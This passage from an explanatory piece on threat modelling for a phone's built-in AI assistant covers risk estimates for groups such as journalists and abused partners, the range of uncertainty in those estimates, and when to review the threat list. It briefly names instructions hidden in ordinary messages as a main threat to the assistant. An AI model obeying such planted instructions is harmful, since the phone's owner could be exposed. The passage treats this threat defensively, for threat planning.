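Adding an optional mode for journalists to the phone's standard software would probably mean less paperwork for the vendor than selling them a special edition. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the guidance treats software variants with different functions as distinct products. An optional mode would also avoid marking the phones' owners as journalists.

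### Uncertain numbers

The product of several guesses can look more reliable than it is. If the chance of attack, the chance of success and the harm could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight. The families' total could then be anywhere from 40,000 to about 2.6 million points, and the total for users of unofficial apps anywhere from 12,500 to 800,000. These ranges overlap, so the maker cannot tell which group suffers more.

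The conclusion about journalists is firmer. Their estimated harm per phone is almost 16 times that of families, the next highest group, so journalists would still rank first if their estimate were eight times too high. They would fall behind only if the families' estimate were also far too low. A calculation like this is useful when the decision stays the same despite such changes, and the maker should publish the range with the result instead of a figure such as 479,950.

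Replacing the numbers with "high", "medium" and "low" only hides the guesses, as with MediaTek's medium rating for its start-up flaw. Numbers at least let a reader see which assumption to challenge.

The maker can also replace some guesses with counts, such as police figures for stolen phones or the number of harmful apps its scanner blocks. Abuse by partners is much harder to count, because victims may not know what happened and have little reason to tell a phone company. A low number of complaints from families is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low.

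### Keeping the list up to date

Lists of attacks go out of date quickly. In *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019), Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues sorted attacks by the attacker's goal and level of access. The survey leaves out instructions to an assistant hidden in text, which are now one of the main threats to our phone. They also considered software side channels less dangerous on personal devices than on servers, because a personal device usually has only one user, but they expected this to change as devices ran more models.

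Its levels of access are much less dated. They range from using the device normally, through measuring its emissions and probing its circuit board, to opening the chip. The hidden text fits the first level because it arrives through an ordinary message or screen. The maker should therefore organise its threat model around who can reach the phone and how, and keep the techniques in a separate list that it can change without rewriting the rest.

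The maker also needs to decide in advance what will prompt a review. A new feature should prompt one, especially if it lets the assistant act on more of the owner's accounts. So should a new chip supplier, an attack on a similar phone, or evidence that an attack has become cheaper, as Android exploits have with AI agents. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to update their risk assessments as appropriate throughout the support period, but it sets no fixed interval. Our maker could give every exclusion an expiry date and a named employee who has to justify renewing it. It should never have excluded "messages that try to instruct the assistant", but it might be safe to exclude "attackers who open the chip" for two years.
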